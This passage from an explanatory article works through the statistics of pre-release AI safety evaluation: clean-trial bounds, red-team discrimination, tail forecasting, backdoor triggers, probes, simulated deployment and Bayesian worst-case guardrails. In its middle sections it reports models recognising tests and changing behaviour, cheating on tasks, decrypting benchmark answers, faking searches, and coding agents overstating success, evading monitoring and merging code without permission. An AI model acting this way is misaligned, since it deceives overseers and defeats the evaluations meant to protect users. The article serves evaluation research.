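| 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000 | 1.16 times towards the lower rate | 1.7 times towards the higher rate | 46,049 |
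| 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 200,000 | 1.02 times towards the lower rate | Almost 2 times towards the higher rate | 460,514 |

When harm is very rare, the evaluator would expect a clean result under both rates, so it gives her almost no evidence about which is correct. A single failure, however, is always about twice as likely under the higher rate. Kaur calculates the harm rate above which a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure. When the lower rate is half the higher one, this threshold is about 0.69/*n*, which is 1 in 750 for a test of 520 prompts and about 1 in 4,300 for the evaluator's 3,000 trials.

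A reproduced failure is also evidence that the model can produce the harmful output. If a procedure gives false positives 1 percent of the time, a confirmed finding multiplies the odds that the model has the capability by 100. Kaur warns against comparing this factor with the small factor for a clean result, because the first is about whether the model can produce the output and the second is about how often it does.

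### An audit of eight test suites

Kaur then checked whether eight widely used evaluation suites are large enough for the claims people make with them. Seven have the 299 prompts needed to rule out a harm rate of 1 percent, but even the largest, with 2,100, has fewer than the 2,995 needed to rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000. A model that is harmful once in 1,000 trials would have a 59 percent chance of giving no harmful replies on AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful requests, and a 73 percent chance on the 313 prompts of StrongREJECT.

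Kaur also simulated comparisons between two models with harm rates of 1 percent and 0.5 percent, running each comparison 8,000 times. The suites detected the difference in 15 to 59 percent of runs, and AdvBench detected it in 23 percent. None reached 80 percent, the usual target. When the higher rate was 8 percent, half of the suites were large enough to reach that target.

Kaur's audit uses only the number of prompts from each suite and assumes the same harm rates for all of them, based on published estimates. She also treated the prompts as independent, which makes suites with many variations of one template look more informative than they are. Two of the suites don't measure harmful replies. XSTest checks whether models refuse safe requests, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. Kaur includes them because people cite all eight suites in support of the same kind of release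 decision. Her figures therefore don't rank the suites by quality, but they show that a clean result on any of them provides little evidence about harms rarer than 1 in 1,000. She suggests that developers publish the upper bound with every clean result, which for AdvBench is 0.57 percent, or 1 in 174.

### Why discrimination matters more than success

Red teams often advertise a high attack success rate. On its own, this doesn't show what it means when the attack fails. Kaur's likelihood ratio also applies to whole campaigns, with *q*₁ as the chance that a campaign succeeds against an unsafe model and *q*₀ as the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one:

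likelihood ratio after *n* failed campaigns = [(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]^n

With her illustrative success rates of 0.9 against unsafe models and 0.1 against acceptable ones, one failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by 9, two by 81 and three by 729. If the rates were 0.9 and 0.85, a campaign would fail against 10 percent of unsafe models and 15 percent of acceptable ones, so five failed campaigns would multiply the odds by 7.6, less than a single failure does at the first pair of rates. If both rates were 0.9, no number of failures would change the odds.

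Kaur calls this property *discrimination*. Published attack success rates do not reveal it, because they give at most the success rate against unsafe models. To estimate that rate, testers need a reference model known to have the dangerous capability, which Kaur calls a *positive control*. The term comes from laboratory science, where researchers check that a test can detect something by running it on a sample known to contain it. The testers run their full campaign against the control several times and count how often they succeed. If they can't get the harmful output from the control either, their failure against the new model is worthless as evidence. Kaur says that AI laboratories routinely build such controls but almost never report how often their procedures succeed against them.

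A few runs against the control are not enough to show that a clean result is strong evidence. If the evaluator's red team breaks the control in ten campaigns out of ten, the 95 percent lower bound on its success rate is 0.05^(1/10), or 74 percent, by the same reasoning as the zero-failure bound. If the campaign breaks 10 percent of acceptable models, a failure against the new model is then worth a factor of at least 3.5. To justify Kaur's illustrative factor of 9, the team would need 29 straight successes against the control. Kaur advises using an upper limit for the success rate against acceptable models, which gives a cautious value for the discrimination.

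The control must also resemble the model under test. A model that recognises the campaign as a test and hides its capability will be harder to break than a control that does not. The success rate measured on the control is then too high for the model under test, so the formula overstates the evidence from a failed campaign.

### Forecasting from near misses

So far each reply has counted only as harmful or harmless. That loses information, because the model can refuse two requests even though one came much closer to succeeding. Jones and colleagues measure this closeness with a request's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a reply sampled from the model shows the unwanted behaviour. They use the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest ones in a much larger deployment.

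The method is based on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. It has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of every request in the test.
2. Convert each one to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with *p* and spreads out the very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high.
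4. Fit a straight line and extend it to rarer requests.

A straight line on this plot means that each time the number of requests grows tenfold, the highest elicitation probability, written as a power of ten, has an exponent that shrinks toward zero by the same proportion. Suppose that, among the evaluator's 3,000 requests, the tenth-highest elicitation probability is 10^−6 and the highest is 10^−4, and that the line runs through both. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4, between 1 request in 300 and 1 in 3,000. Extending the line gives 10^−2.67, or about 0.2 percent, for 1 request in 30,000, then 1.7 percent for 1 in 300,000 and 6.5 percent for 1 in 3 million. The evaluator could thus learn from a test without any harmful replies that some requests in use will succeed fairly often.

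Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological topics. For each, a model without the usual safety training wrote 100,000 requests. The researchers made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these and checked them against sets of 10,000 to 90,000, using two Claude models and their base versions. Across all settings, 72 percent of forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten of the true value. This rose to 86 percent when they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000. The method's forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

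Most of these experiments measured the probability of one sentence, which is quick to calculate but leaves out every other way of giving the same help. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 requests and searched them for a keyword. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of only about 1.5. But sampling on this scale takes a lot of compute, and 100 replies are usually too few to detect an elicitation probability much below 1 percent.

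Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use *importance sampling* to estimate small probabilities with fewer samples. They alter the model's internal activations to make it more likely to comply, then sample replies from this unsafe version. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times more likely than the original to write a particular harmful reply, that reply counts as one-thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, this method can estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples would usually contain no harmful reply.

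Their results also show that testing one reply per request can miss harmful behavior. They sent 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five small models. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely reply was harmful for 1.6 percent of the requests, but after 10,000 sampled replies per request, 74 percent had produced at least one harmful reply. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3 to 18 percent. Some of this increase could come from scoring errors, since a judge that wrongly flags 1 reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply for 63 percent of requests. Even so, a request that produces a harmful reply once in thousands of attempts matters if many people send it.

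Schwarzer and Niekum identify two assumptions behind forecasting from near misses. The points must continue along a straight line as far as the evaluator wants to extrapolate, and the test must include the kinds of request that will score highest in deployment. They tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

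The second assumption can fail even when the evaluator samples from the right distribution. Suppose that 1 misuse request in 10,000 always gets a harmful reply. Her 3,000 requests would include none of these about 74 percent of the time, and the ten highest scores would then give no sign of them. Her zero-failure bound would still be correct, because a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 is well below 0.0998 percent. A forecast can cover rarer failures than the bound can, but it relies on an assumption about the shape of the tail that the bound doesn't need. Schwarzer and Niekum conclude that when common requests carry little information about rare ones, no forecasting method can make up for the missing information. They propose fine-tuning the model itself to make its worst failures easier to predict, and in two artificial settings this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60.

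### Proving a minimum level of harm

A different approach proves a minimum probability of a harmful reply to one fixed prompt. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that a language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The possible replies form a branching tree, and the probability of each reply is the product of the token probabilities along its branch. If a harmful reply consists of three tokens with probabilities of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.8, the model will produce it with probability 0.004, so the total probability of harm on that prompt is at least 0.004. Each additional harmful reply found raises this minimum by its own probability.

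The full tree is far too large to search, so Nazeri and colleagues look first at branches that are both fairly probable and likely to turn harmful. To judge which branches are likely to turn harmful, they compare the model's internal activations on 64 harmful and 64 harmless replies, then favour branches whose activations resemble those of the harmful replies. If this guide works badly, the search finds less harm and the bound is lower, but still valid. More computing can raise the bound but never lower it.

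In one experiment, Llama 3.2 3B was asked for the ingredients of an explosive, and ordinary sampling and a tree search could each generate about 1,000 tokens. Sampling produced around 70 replies, none of them harmful, which gave a Clopper-Pearson interval of 0 to about 5 percent for the chance of a harmful reply. At the same settings, the tree search proved that this chance was at least 1 in 1.7 million. With Microsoft's Phi-4 and a differently worded request, the best lower bound was only about 3 in 100 trillion, which proves that harm is possible but has little practical meaning.

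The proof depends on the researchers' definition of harm, which must count a reply as harmful once it has become harmful, whatever follows. In the explosives experiments, the rule counted any reply that named one of three chemicals, even if it did so in passing and then refused to help. A judge who reads the whole reply might not consider it harmful. The method also requires access to the model's token probabilities and internal activations, and the result applies to one prompt under one set of sampling settings.

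The evaluator could run this search on the requests with the highest elicitation probabilities. A lower bound above zero on any of them would rule out the hypothesis that the model is never harmful, which clean trials can never do. But it would rarely show that the model fails her requirement. Suppose one request makes up 1 in 1,000 of all misuse requests, and the search proves that its probability of drawing a harmful reply is at least 1 in 1.7 million. That adds less than one in a billion to the lower bound on the harm rate.

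## Hypotheses the tests cannot separate, and evidence that can

The zero-failure bound of 0.0998 percent applies to the mix of requests that the evaluator tested. To apply it to the assistant's users, she has to assume that they send the same mix and that the model treats their requests as it treated hers. Without some such assumption, 3,000 clean trials put no upper limit on the harm rate in use. If users sent nothing resembling her test requests, a model could pass a test of any size by refusing everything she tried, yet comply with everything users ask.

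A *linking assumption* is a premise that connects a model's behaviour under test with its behaviour in deployment. A simple one caps how much more common any kind of request can be in deployment than in the test. If the cap is three times, and the model treats each kind the same way in both settings, the harm rate in deployment is at most three times the rate under test, so the evaluator's bound becomes 0.3 percent. The assumption fails for the encoded requests in the running example. They occur in deployment but not in her test, so no multiple of their share in the test equals their share in deployment.

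Kaur lists three conditions for inferring deployment behaviour from a test. The test needs enough trials, its inputs must represent those in deployment, and the model's robustness must extend beyond the specific prompts in the test. The zero-failure bound deals only with the number of trials.

### How much the untested part can add

Suppose that 99 percent of the misuse requests in use come from the distribution the evaluator tested, and that she knows nothing about the other 1 percent. The harm rate on the tested part is at most 0.0998 percent, at the usual 95 percent standard. The rate on the rest could be anything from 0 to 100 percent, so

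0 ≤ harm rate in use ≤ 0.99 × 0.0998% + 0.01 × 100% ≈ 1.1%

This is partial identification, as with the imperfect judge. About nine-tenths of the upper limit comes from the 1 percent of requests she didn't test. Running 3 million clean trials instead of 3,000 would lower the limit only from 1.1 to 1.0 percent.

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives a similar rule for any two mixes of inputs. If the probability of every set of inputs differs by at most one percentage point between the mixes, switching from one mix to the other changes the harm rate by at most one percentage point.

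To get below 1 in 1,000, the evaluator has to shrink the untested part or learn something about it. With her 3,000 trials, the bound on the tested part alone is already close to that limit. With 30,000 clean trials, that bound falls to 0.01 percent, and she would meet the requirement if the untested part made up less than 0.09 percent of requests. If it made up 1 percent, she would have to show that the model complies with no more than 9 percent of those requests.

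She also needs evidence for the 99 percent figure. If the developer has logs from an earlier assistant, she could draw misuse requests from them at random and check whether she had tested each kind. If she drew 299 requests and had tested every kind among them, she could say with 95 percent confidence that her tests cover at least 99 percent of the misuse requests in the logs. Her conclusion would then depend on two bounds, each with a 5 percent chance of error, so she could claim only 90 percent confidence in it. She would also be assuming that the new assistant attracts the same requests as the old one.

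### A theorem about models that recognise tests

Covering every kind of request isn't enough if the model can tell that it is being tested. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, analyses this case. A hypothesis there specifies how probable each reply is, given the conversation so far and any signal about whether the conversation is a test. The signal might be the wording of the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. The theorem makes three assumptions:

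- **Finite testing:** the evaluator observes behaviour only on a finite set of conversations.
- **Conditional behaviour:** the hypotheses include models whose replies can depend on the signal.
- **Hidden divergence:** at least two hypotheses agree on every conversation in the test but differ on others.

Santos-Grueiro concludes that no test of this kind can distinguish those two hypotheses by behaviour alone, which makes them *observationally equivalent*. The proof multiplies the probabilities of the evaluator's messages by the probabilities of the model's replies, then averages over the signal. The evaluator's messages follow the same rules whichever hypothesis is true, and the model's replies are the same under both. Every transcript therefore has the same probability under both hypotheses, as does every score calculated from the transcripts, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1.

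Santos-Grueiro illustrates the problem with simulated agents that cross a grid with deadly lava tiles. Guardrails always mark the safe bridge in the test but appear only half the time in use. One agent always avoids the lava, while another takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails. Over 100,000 runs each, the first agent failed in 0.009 percent of test runs and the second in 0.008 percent. In use, the first failed in 0.024 percent and the second in 48.4 percent.

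Santos-Grueiro then built a language model with such a switch by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on about 1,500 examples. The model learned to output a "refuse" label when the system prompt announced a test and a "comply" label when it announced deployment. On new requests with the same system prompts, it chose the intended label every time. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the system prompts without changing their meaning, it chose the intended label in only 459 of 2,880 cases, or 15.9 percent. It produced no valid label in two-thirds of cases, and 959 of the 960 valid labels were "refuse", whether the prompt described a test or deployment.

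The model had therefore learned to react to particular wording rather than to the idea of a test. The experiment shows that ordinary fine-tuning can create a switch with few resources. Santos-Grueiro uses this result to answer the objection that training favours simpler behaviour, but the answer is incomplete. The training examples taught the switch directly, so the result gives little evidence about how often one would arise unintentionally.

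The theorem adds little to the fact that tests are finite. The hidden-divergence assumption is almost the same as the conclusion, and Santos-Grueiro acknowledges that the existence of such hypotheses "follows directly from the finite support" of testing. The proof holds even if the model doesn't recognise tests, as the encoded requests in the running example show.

The theorem also applies only to conversations that the test could never produce, not to those it happened to miss. If the evaluator drew her 3,000 requests at random from everything users send, under exactly the conditions of use, only chance could mislead her. But if something marks every conversation as a test, the theorem still applies however many kinds of request she adds.

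### How far behaviour can differ

Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on the gap. A model can behave differently in tests and in use only if something it observes differs between them. *Mutual information*, written *I*, measures how much those observations reveal about which setting the model is in. If tests and use are equally likely, *I* runs from 0, when the observations reveal nothing, to about 0.69, when they reveal the setting completely. Then

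difference in behaviour ≤ √(2I)

The difference in behaviour is the most that the probability of any set of replies can change between the two settings. Harmful replies are one such set, so the harm rates can't differ by more than this.

Suppose everything the model observes amounts to a hint about whether it is being tested, and the hint is right 51 percent of the time. Then *I* is about 0.0002, and the harm rates in testing and real use could differ by up to 2 percentage points, which is 20 times the evaluator's limit. To keep the difference within 0.1 percentage points, the hint could be right no more than 50.05 percent of the time. If *I* is 0.5 or more, the bound allows any difference in harm rates. The bound is therefore useful to her only if her test is almost identical to real use, and she can't measure *I* directly. If a detector fails to distinguish her test from real use, that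 doesn't show *I* is small, because the detector may be a poor one.

### The error that more analysis cannot remove

Srivastava approaches the problem by calculating how wrong an estimate of the harm rate must be. Imagine a model that behaves exactly like a safe one except on certain inputs, called triggers. Four quantities describe the problem:

- *ε* is the largest share of test inputs that are triggers.
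- *δ* is the smallest share of inputs in use that are triggers.
- *L* is the difference between the average harm on triggers and on other inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- *m* is the number of test inputs, which the evaluator draws independently from a fixed distribution.

However she analyses the results, her average error for either the safe model or the triggered one must be at least

(δL / 4) × (1 − ε)^m

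Suppose triggers make up 1 in 10,000 test requests but 1 in 10 requests in use, and the model always complies with them. After 3,000 trials the bound is 0.025 × 0.741, or about 0.0185. This is an error of 1.85 percentage points, more than 18 times the harm rate the evaluator will accept.

The error is unavoidable because the test has a 74 percent chance of containing no triggers. When it contains none, the results are the same whether the true harm rate is 0 or 10 percent, so the evaluator must report the same number in both cases. If she reports zero, she is right about the safe model, but her estimates for the triggered one are 7.4 percentage points too low on average. Her best compromise is to report about 4.3 percent after a clean result, which makes her average error about 4.3 points for either model. Srivastava's bound is lower because the proof uses a looser inequality.

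More trials lower the bound only if the test distribution contains triggers. In that case, 30,000 trials lower it to 0.12 percentage points, since the evaluator would probably have encountered a trigger by then. Otherwise, the bound stays at 2.5 points however many trials she runs.

For an evaluator who adapts her requests to earlier replies, Srivastava proves a lower bound of

(εL / 4) × (1 − mε)

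With the same numbers, this bound is 0.00175 percentage points, about a thousand times smaller than the bound for a fixed distribution and well within the evaluator's limit. The proof places triggers at random among all possible inputs, so earlier replies cannot be used to locate them. On average, these triggers are no more common in use than in the test, which is why the bound contains *ε* and not *δ*.

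Adaptive red teaming may still help despite this result, because real attacks often come in families and a partial success can suggest what to try next. Srivastava leaves open how much it helps when triggers are related in this way. A separate proof, based on standard cryptographic assumptions, describes a model that receives a secret trigger in every input during deployment. No evaluator with realistic computing power could find the trigger by querying the model, provided she can't run the function that checks for it.

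### Are such models realistic?

Not all of these hypotheses are as contrived as they can look. A gap in safety training is enough to make a model fail on an unusual kind of request, without any hidden mechanism. Srivastava accepts that worst-case proofs don't show that typical models hide triggers. The idea that a model recognises tests and behaves differently in them is less plausible at first, but researchers have now measured both the recognition and the change in behaviour.

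*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) compared OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in real conversations, ordinary tests, and simulated conversations built from real ones. Separate copies of the model judged whether each conversation was a test, and other monitors read the model's written reasoning.

| Measure | Real use | Simulated use | Ordinary tests |
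|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the model classifies the conversation as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| The reasoning states that this is an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% in alignment tests, 0% in capability tests |
| The reasoning discusses how others oversee or score the model | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8–76% |

The classifications seemed to depend mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Some models from developers other than OpenAI also recognize tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models with downloadable weights and found that all of them represent tests and deployment differently at some internal layers. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Singapore laboratory Neo Research gave the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 an evaluation-awareness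 score of 60 percent.

How often a model mentions being tested is a poor measure of how often it recognises a test. According to Forkast, a news site, the evaluation organisation Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16 percent of samples, down from 43 percent for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may recognise fewer tests, or it may just mention them less often.

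The effect of evaluation awareness on behaviour is harder to establish. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which uses readings of the model's internal activity. In 43 percent of audit transcripts, these readings suggested that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier Claude models. As cheema points out, the card contains almost no estimate of whether the choices became safer or more dangerous, or by how much.

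Some experiments suggest that tests make models look safer than they are. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested, and decreased when they added it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small, tentative experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 faced a task that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt included a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57 to 53 percent.

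Other results conflict with this. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that six models behaved less safely in OpenAI's agent safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions shifted its success rate in opposite directions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or removing stated awareness of being tested had at most small effects on the answers of several open-weight models.

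A test of ability can also give misleading results if the model recognises the test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a web research benchmark and decrypted its answers.

The evaluator therefore can't dismiss the hypothesis that her assistant behaves differently when it is being tested, though she still has to judge how plausible that is for her model. She also can't correct her results by a standard factor, because the effect varies in size and direction between models and tests. Combining many recognisable tests may not help much. Kaur notes that if a model adopts a single strategy once it infers that it is being tested, all the results depend on that one decision, which limits what they can reveal together.

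### Looking inside the model

Two models that give the same replies for different reasons may differ in their internal activity. A *probe* is a small classifier used to find such differences in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Santos-Grueiro considers access to a model's internals the most natural way around the theorem, but does not claim that current tools can guarantee safety.

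The evaluator would learn little from finding that the assistant represents tests and deployment differently. All six models in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* did so, which suggests that safe and unsafe models alike would trigger the probe. The evaluator would learn more by suppressing that internal signal and repeating the 3,000 requests. Harmful replies would then suggest that the original clean result depended on the model recognising the test. Another clean result would be evidence against this, but only if the intervention removed the model's recognition of the test and changed nothing else relevant. That condition is hard to meet. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* reports that when Abdelnabi and Salem altered models' awareness of tests in this way, the effects on safety varied in size and direction.

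Srivastava considers a probe that looks for triggers directly. Its quality, *γ*, is its sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1, so a perfect probe scores 1 and random guessing scores 0. To estimate the harm rate in use to within a margin *r*, with at most a probability *η* of missing it, Srivastava calculates that it is enough to have

m ≥ 18 / (γ²r²) × ln(12/η)

samples from real use and the same number from tests. If the probe is right about 90 percent of triggers and 90 percent of other inputs, *γ* is 0.8. A margin of one percentage point at the 95 percent standard then takes about 1.5 million samples of each kind, and a margin of 0.1 points takes about 150 million.

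The evaluator should not rely on these exact numbers, because the proof contains an error. It corrects the harm rates for the probe's mistakes without accounting for how many inputs the probe flagged and how many it passed. Suppose 1 in 10 inputs in use is a trigger, and the model is harmful on exactly those inputs. The true harm rate is then 10 percent, but with the 90 percent probe, the formula's estimate would settle at about 1.2 percent, even with unlimited samples from use. Despite the error, a weaker probe or a narrower margin does require many more samples.

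The method also needs samples from real use, which the evaluator doesn't have before release. If she had them and could trust her judge, she could score the replies directly, and about 18,000 replies would be enough for a margin of one percentage point. A probe is more useful where the judge can't recognise the harm, but then she needs a positive control to measure the probe's accuracy. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* provides one for evaluation awareness, with a marker that labels each case in which the model recognises a test. She must still assume that a probe that works on the control also works on her assistant.

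### Building tests from real traffic

Tests that closely resemble real use leave less room for a model to behave differently in the two settings. Williams and colleagues build such tests by taking conversations between users and an earlier model, cutting each one off after a user's message, and having the new model write the next reply. In the table above, these simulated conversations looked like tests about as often as real ones did. This fits the hypothesis that the model could not tell the two apart, although a better detector might find cues that this one missed.

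Williams and colleagues also compared their forecasts with what happened after release, in a study of about 1.3 million conversations across four releases. For misbehaviours whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate on average than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It was more accurate mainly where rates had changed substantially.

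The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later measured 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software environments. Without those differences, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

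To allow for a 21-fold error, the evaluator would have to show a simulated harm rate below 1 in 21,000, which takes about 63,000 trials with no harm. That margin comes from one company's models and might still be too small for hers.

Simulation relies on future requests resembling past ones, but attackers adapt to each new model, and new features attract new uses. A simulation is also a finite sample, so it tends to miss rare failures.

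Outside evaluators also lack access to the developer's logs. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, as a substitute. Forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data.

### Holding back families of attacks

Training a model to refuse known attacks may teach it to recognise only those attacks. To check for this, the evaluator can keep whole families of attacks, such as requests in code or in the past tense, out of both the training data and the developer's own tests. If the model resists these unfamiliar families, that is evidence for Kaur's condition that robustness extends beyond the prompts in the test. Resisting new examples from familiar families would be much weaker evidence.

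Held-back families can also lower the 1.1 percent bound. Suppose the untested 1 percent of requests consists of unfamiliar attacks, and the evaluator cautiously counts each family as one trial. If 32 families produced no failures, the zero-failure bound would put the model's compliance rate on such requests below 9 percent. Together with 30,000 clean trials on ordinary misuse requests, this would bring the upper limit for the whole mix just below 1 in 1,000. Each bound again has a 5 percent chance of error, so her confidence in the combined result would be 90 percent.

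The calculation is valid only if the held-back families are a random sample of the unfamiliar attacks users will send, weighted by how often they send them. Nobody can draw such a sample, because some of those attacks don't exist yet, so the evaluator has to argue instead that the held-back families are at least as difficult for the model as future ones will be. She also has to be sure that the developer kept them out of training, which is hard to verify for attacks that are already public.

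### Monitoring after release

Once people are using the assistant, the evaluator can examine its replies to them directly. If she draws 3,000 misuse requests at random from live traffic and all the replies are harmless, the 0.0998 percent bound applies to real use during the period she sampled, and she no longer has to assume that her test resembled real use.

Monitoring real use can find problems that are common enough to matter. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with AI coding agents. About 2 percent contained severe cases of overstating success, and about 2 percent severe cases of evading monitoring. Some agents merged code without permission or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work.

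Failures in use can also improve later tests. OpenAI paused internal use of a model designed for long tasks after a series of incidents, then built new tests from the failures. It found that better results on those tests led to safer behaviour in use, which is evidence that the test results are linked to behaviour in deployment.

Monitoring depends on finding the relevant conversations. If 1 request in 1,000 is an attempt at misuse, the evaluator must find 3,000 attempts among about 3 million requests, probably with an automated filter. A filter that overlooks encoded requests would leave the same gap as her original test. The judge must also recognise harmful replies, and the model must not behave differently when it detects monitoring.

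Developers also get this evidence only after users have been exposed to the model. A developer can reduce the damage by releasing the assistant to a small group first, but must assume that later users will behave like the early ones. That assumption is weakest for deliberate misuse, because an attacker who finds a working method has good reason to save it until the assistant is widely available.

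## Taking the worst case over plausible hypotheses

Even after testing held-back attacks and monitoring early users, the evaluator will still have some hypotheses under which the assistant is dangerous. A simple and cautious response is to report the highest harm rate that any hypothesis in the consistent set predicts. If the true hypothesis is in the set, the true harm rate can't be higher than the one she reports.

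In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) explain the reasoning by imagining a committee of wise people. Every member has a theory that fits the data equally well, and one of them is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' estimates of a risk, the result can be too low, because the other members' estimates can pull it below the right one. The highest estimate can't be too low, because it is at least as high as the estimate of the member who is right.

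This rule is uninformative if the evaluator allows every hypothesis, because no number of clean trials can rule out that the model is harmful on every input she didn't test. To get a useful worst case, she has to exclude some hypotheses but keep the true one.

### Dropping implausible hypotheses

Bengio and colleagues use posterior probabilities to decide which hypotheses to drop. They built their method for a guardrail that checks each action a running AI system proposes and blocks those that might be too risky. An evaluator who uses it for a release decision extends it by replacing their theories of the world with her hypotheses about the assistant, and the probability that one action causes harm with the assistant's rate of harm in use.

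Their Proposition 3.3 concerns the hypothesis with the largest product of posterior and predicted probability of harm. If observations are independent and come from a fixed distribution, then given enough of them, this hypothesis predicts at least as high a probability of harm as the true one. The true hypothesis eventually has the highest posterior, so a rival can only have a larger product if it predicts a higher probability of harm.

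The proof requires the hypotheses to be distinct, meaning no two are observationally equivalent. Each observation adds, on average, a fixed amount to the log odds of the true hypothesis over a rival. This amount, the *relative entropy*, measures how differently the two hypotheses predict the observations. If the assistant is never harmful, each trial adds about 0.001 to the log odds of that hypothesis over the hypothesis that it is harmful once in 1,000 trials. Over 3,000 trials, this multiplies the odds by about 20, the factor found earlier. Each trial adds nothing to the log odds over the hypothesis that the assistant is harmless only in tests, so that hypothesis and the never-harmful one violate the condition.

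The method can then be permanently wrong. Suppose that under two hypotheses the model is harmless in tests. Under the first, which has a prior of 10 percent, it is harmful on 1 percent of requests in use. Under the second, which has a prior of 0.1 percent, it is harmful on 50 percent. The product of probability and harm rate is twice as large for the first hypothesis as for the second, and clean trials never change that ratio. If the second is true, the evaluator will report a harm rate of 1 percent instead of 50 percent, however long she tests. Proposition 3.3 also doesn't specify how many observations are enough, so she couldn't be sure that 3,000 were sufficient even if all her hypotheses were distinct.

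### A cut-off with a guarantee

Proposition 4.5 requires neither independent observations nor distinct hypotheses. The evaluator ranks her hypotheses from the highest posterior to the lowest and chooses a cut-off, α, between 0 and 1. She keeps the hypothesis in position *n* if

posterior of hypothesis *n* ≥ α × (sum of the posteriors of hypotheses 1 to *n*)

She then reports the highest harm rate among the hypotheses she kept. Let δ be the chance of error she will accept, such as 0.05. The guarantee is that if

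α < δ × prior of the true hypothesis

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true harm rate is no higher than the one she reports.

The proof depends on how far the posterior of the true hypothesis can fall. Bengio and colleagues compare 1 divided by that posterior to the price of a stock. Under Bayes' rule, the price does not rise on average. If it had more than a δ chance of ever rising by a factor of 1/δ, an investor could expect to profit by buying the stock and waiting for that rise. For a true hypothesis with a prior of 5 percent, the price starts at 20. With δ at 0.05, the chance that it ever reaches 400 is at most 5 percent, so the posterior stays above 0.25 percent with at least 95 percent probability. The sum in the rule can't exceed 1, so any hypothesis with a posterior above α stays in the set. If α is below 0.25 percent, the true hypothesis therefore stays in the set with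 at least 95 percent probability.

The guarantee holds at every stage of testing, so the evaluator can check the results after each batch and stop whenever she likes. In principle it also covers a red team that bases each prompt on the last reply, but each hypothesis must then assign a probability to the whole sequence of replies, which is much harder to specify than a single harm rate.

Bengio and colleagues discuss two equivalent hypotheses, one that the data show when harm has occurred and another that they show when the system has recorded harm. While the recording works, the odds between the two never change. If it fails, the data favour the hypothesis about recorded harm, because the observer sees only the recordings. They conclude that nobody should expect the data to favour the hypothesis about real harm, but that a small enough α will very probably keep both hypotheses in the set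 for as long as the recording works. An evaluator whose automated judge might miss harmful replies faces the same problem.

### Five hypotheses after 3,000 clean trials

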